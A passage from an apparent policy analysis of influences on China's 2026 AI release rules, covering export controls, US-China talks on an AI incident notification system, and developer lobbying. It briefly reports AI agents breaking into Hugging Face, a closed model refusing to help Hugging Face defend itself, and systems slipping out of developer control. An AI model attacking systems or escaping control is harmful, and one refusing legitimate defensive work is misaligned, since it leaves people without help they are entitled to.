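Mythos and the fear of losing technology are the best-supported influences on release decisions, because people with knowledge of the talks named them. The scientists and the ministry could have become concerned at nearly the same time because both were reacting to Mythos, not because one was following the other. The London statement on cyberattacks came in the same month as Mythos.

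American controls probably mattered in a more general way. People Graylin met said their main grievance was export controls and blacklists, not tariffs. Beijing's draft resembles the American measures that Beijing objects to, but the resemblance alone doesn't show whether the ministry wanted to retaliate, gain leverage, or simply protect its own industry by a familiar method.

The break-in at Hugging Face could have influenced the October draft or DeepSeek's policy, but officials could cite it as easily for keeping models open as for restricting them. The agents belonged to an American company that keeps its best models closed. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection as Graylin, recounts that an American closed model refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the defenders used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead. The incident more strongly supports the scientists' point that a system can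 slip out of its developer's control before anyone releases it.

Talks between the two governments came later still. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks". Four days later in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other about AI safety problems. The system would flag incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) adds that American export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The system would leave both countries free to decide what their companies publish, but it could give Beijing the early warning that the experts' argument for continued openness depends on.

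On the public record, the developers had more influence on the ministry's draft than the scientists did. No account of the ministry's talks mentions the red lines or officials consulting a signatory as a scientist. Z.ai attended, but as a company whose models the rules might restrict. Lawyers involved in the later consultations said the ministry had accommodated many of the companies' concerns.
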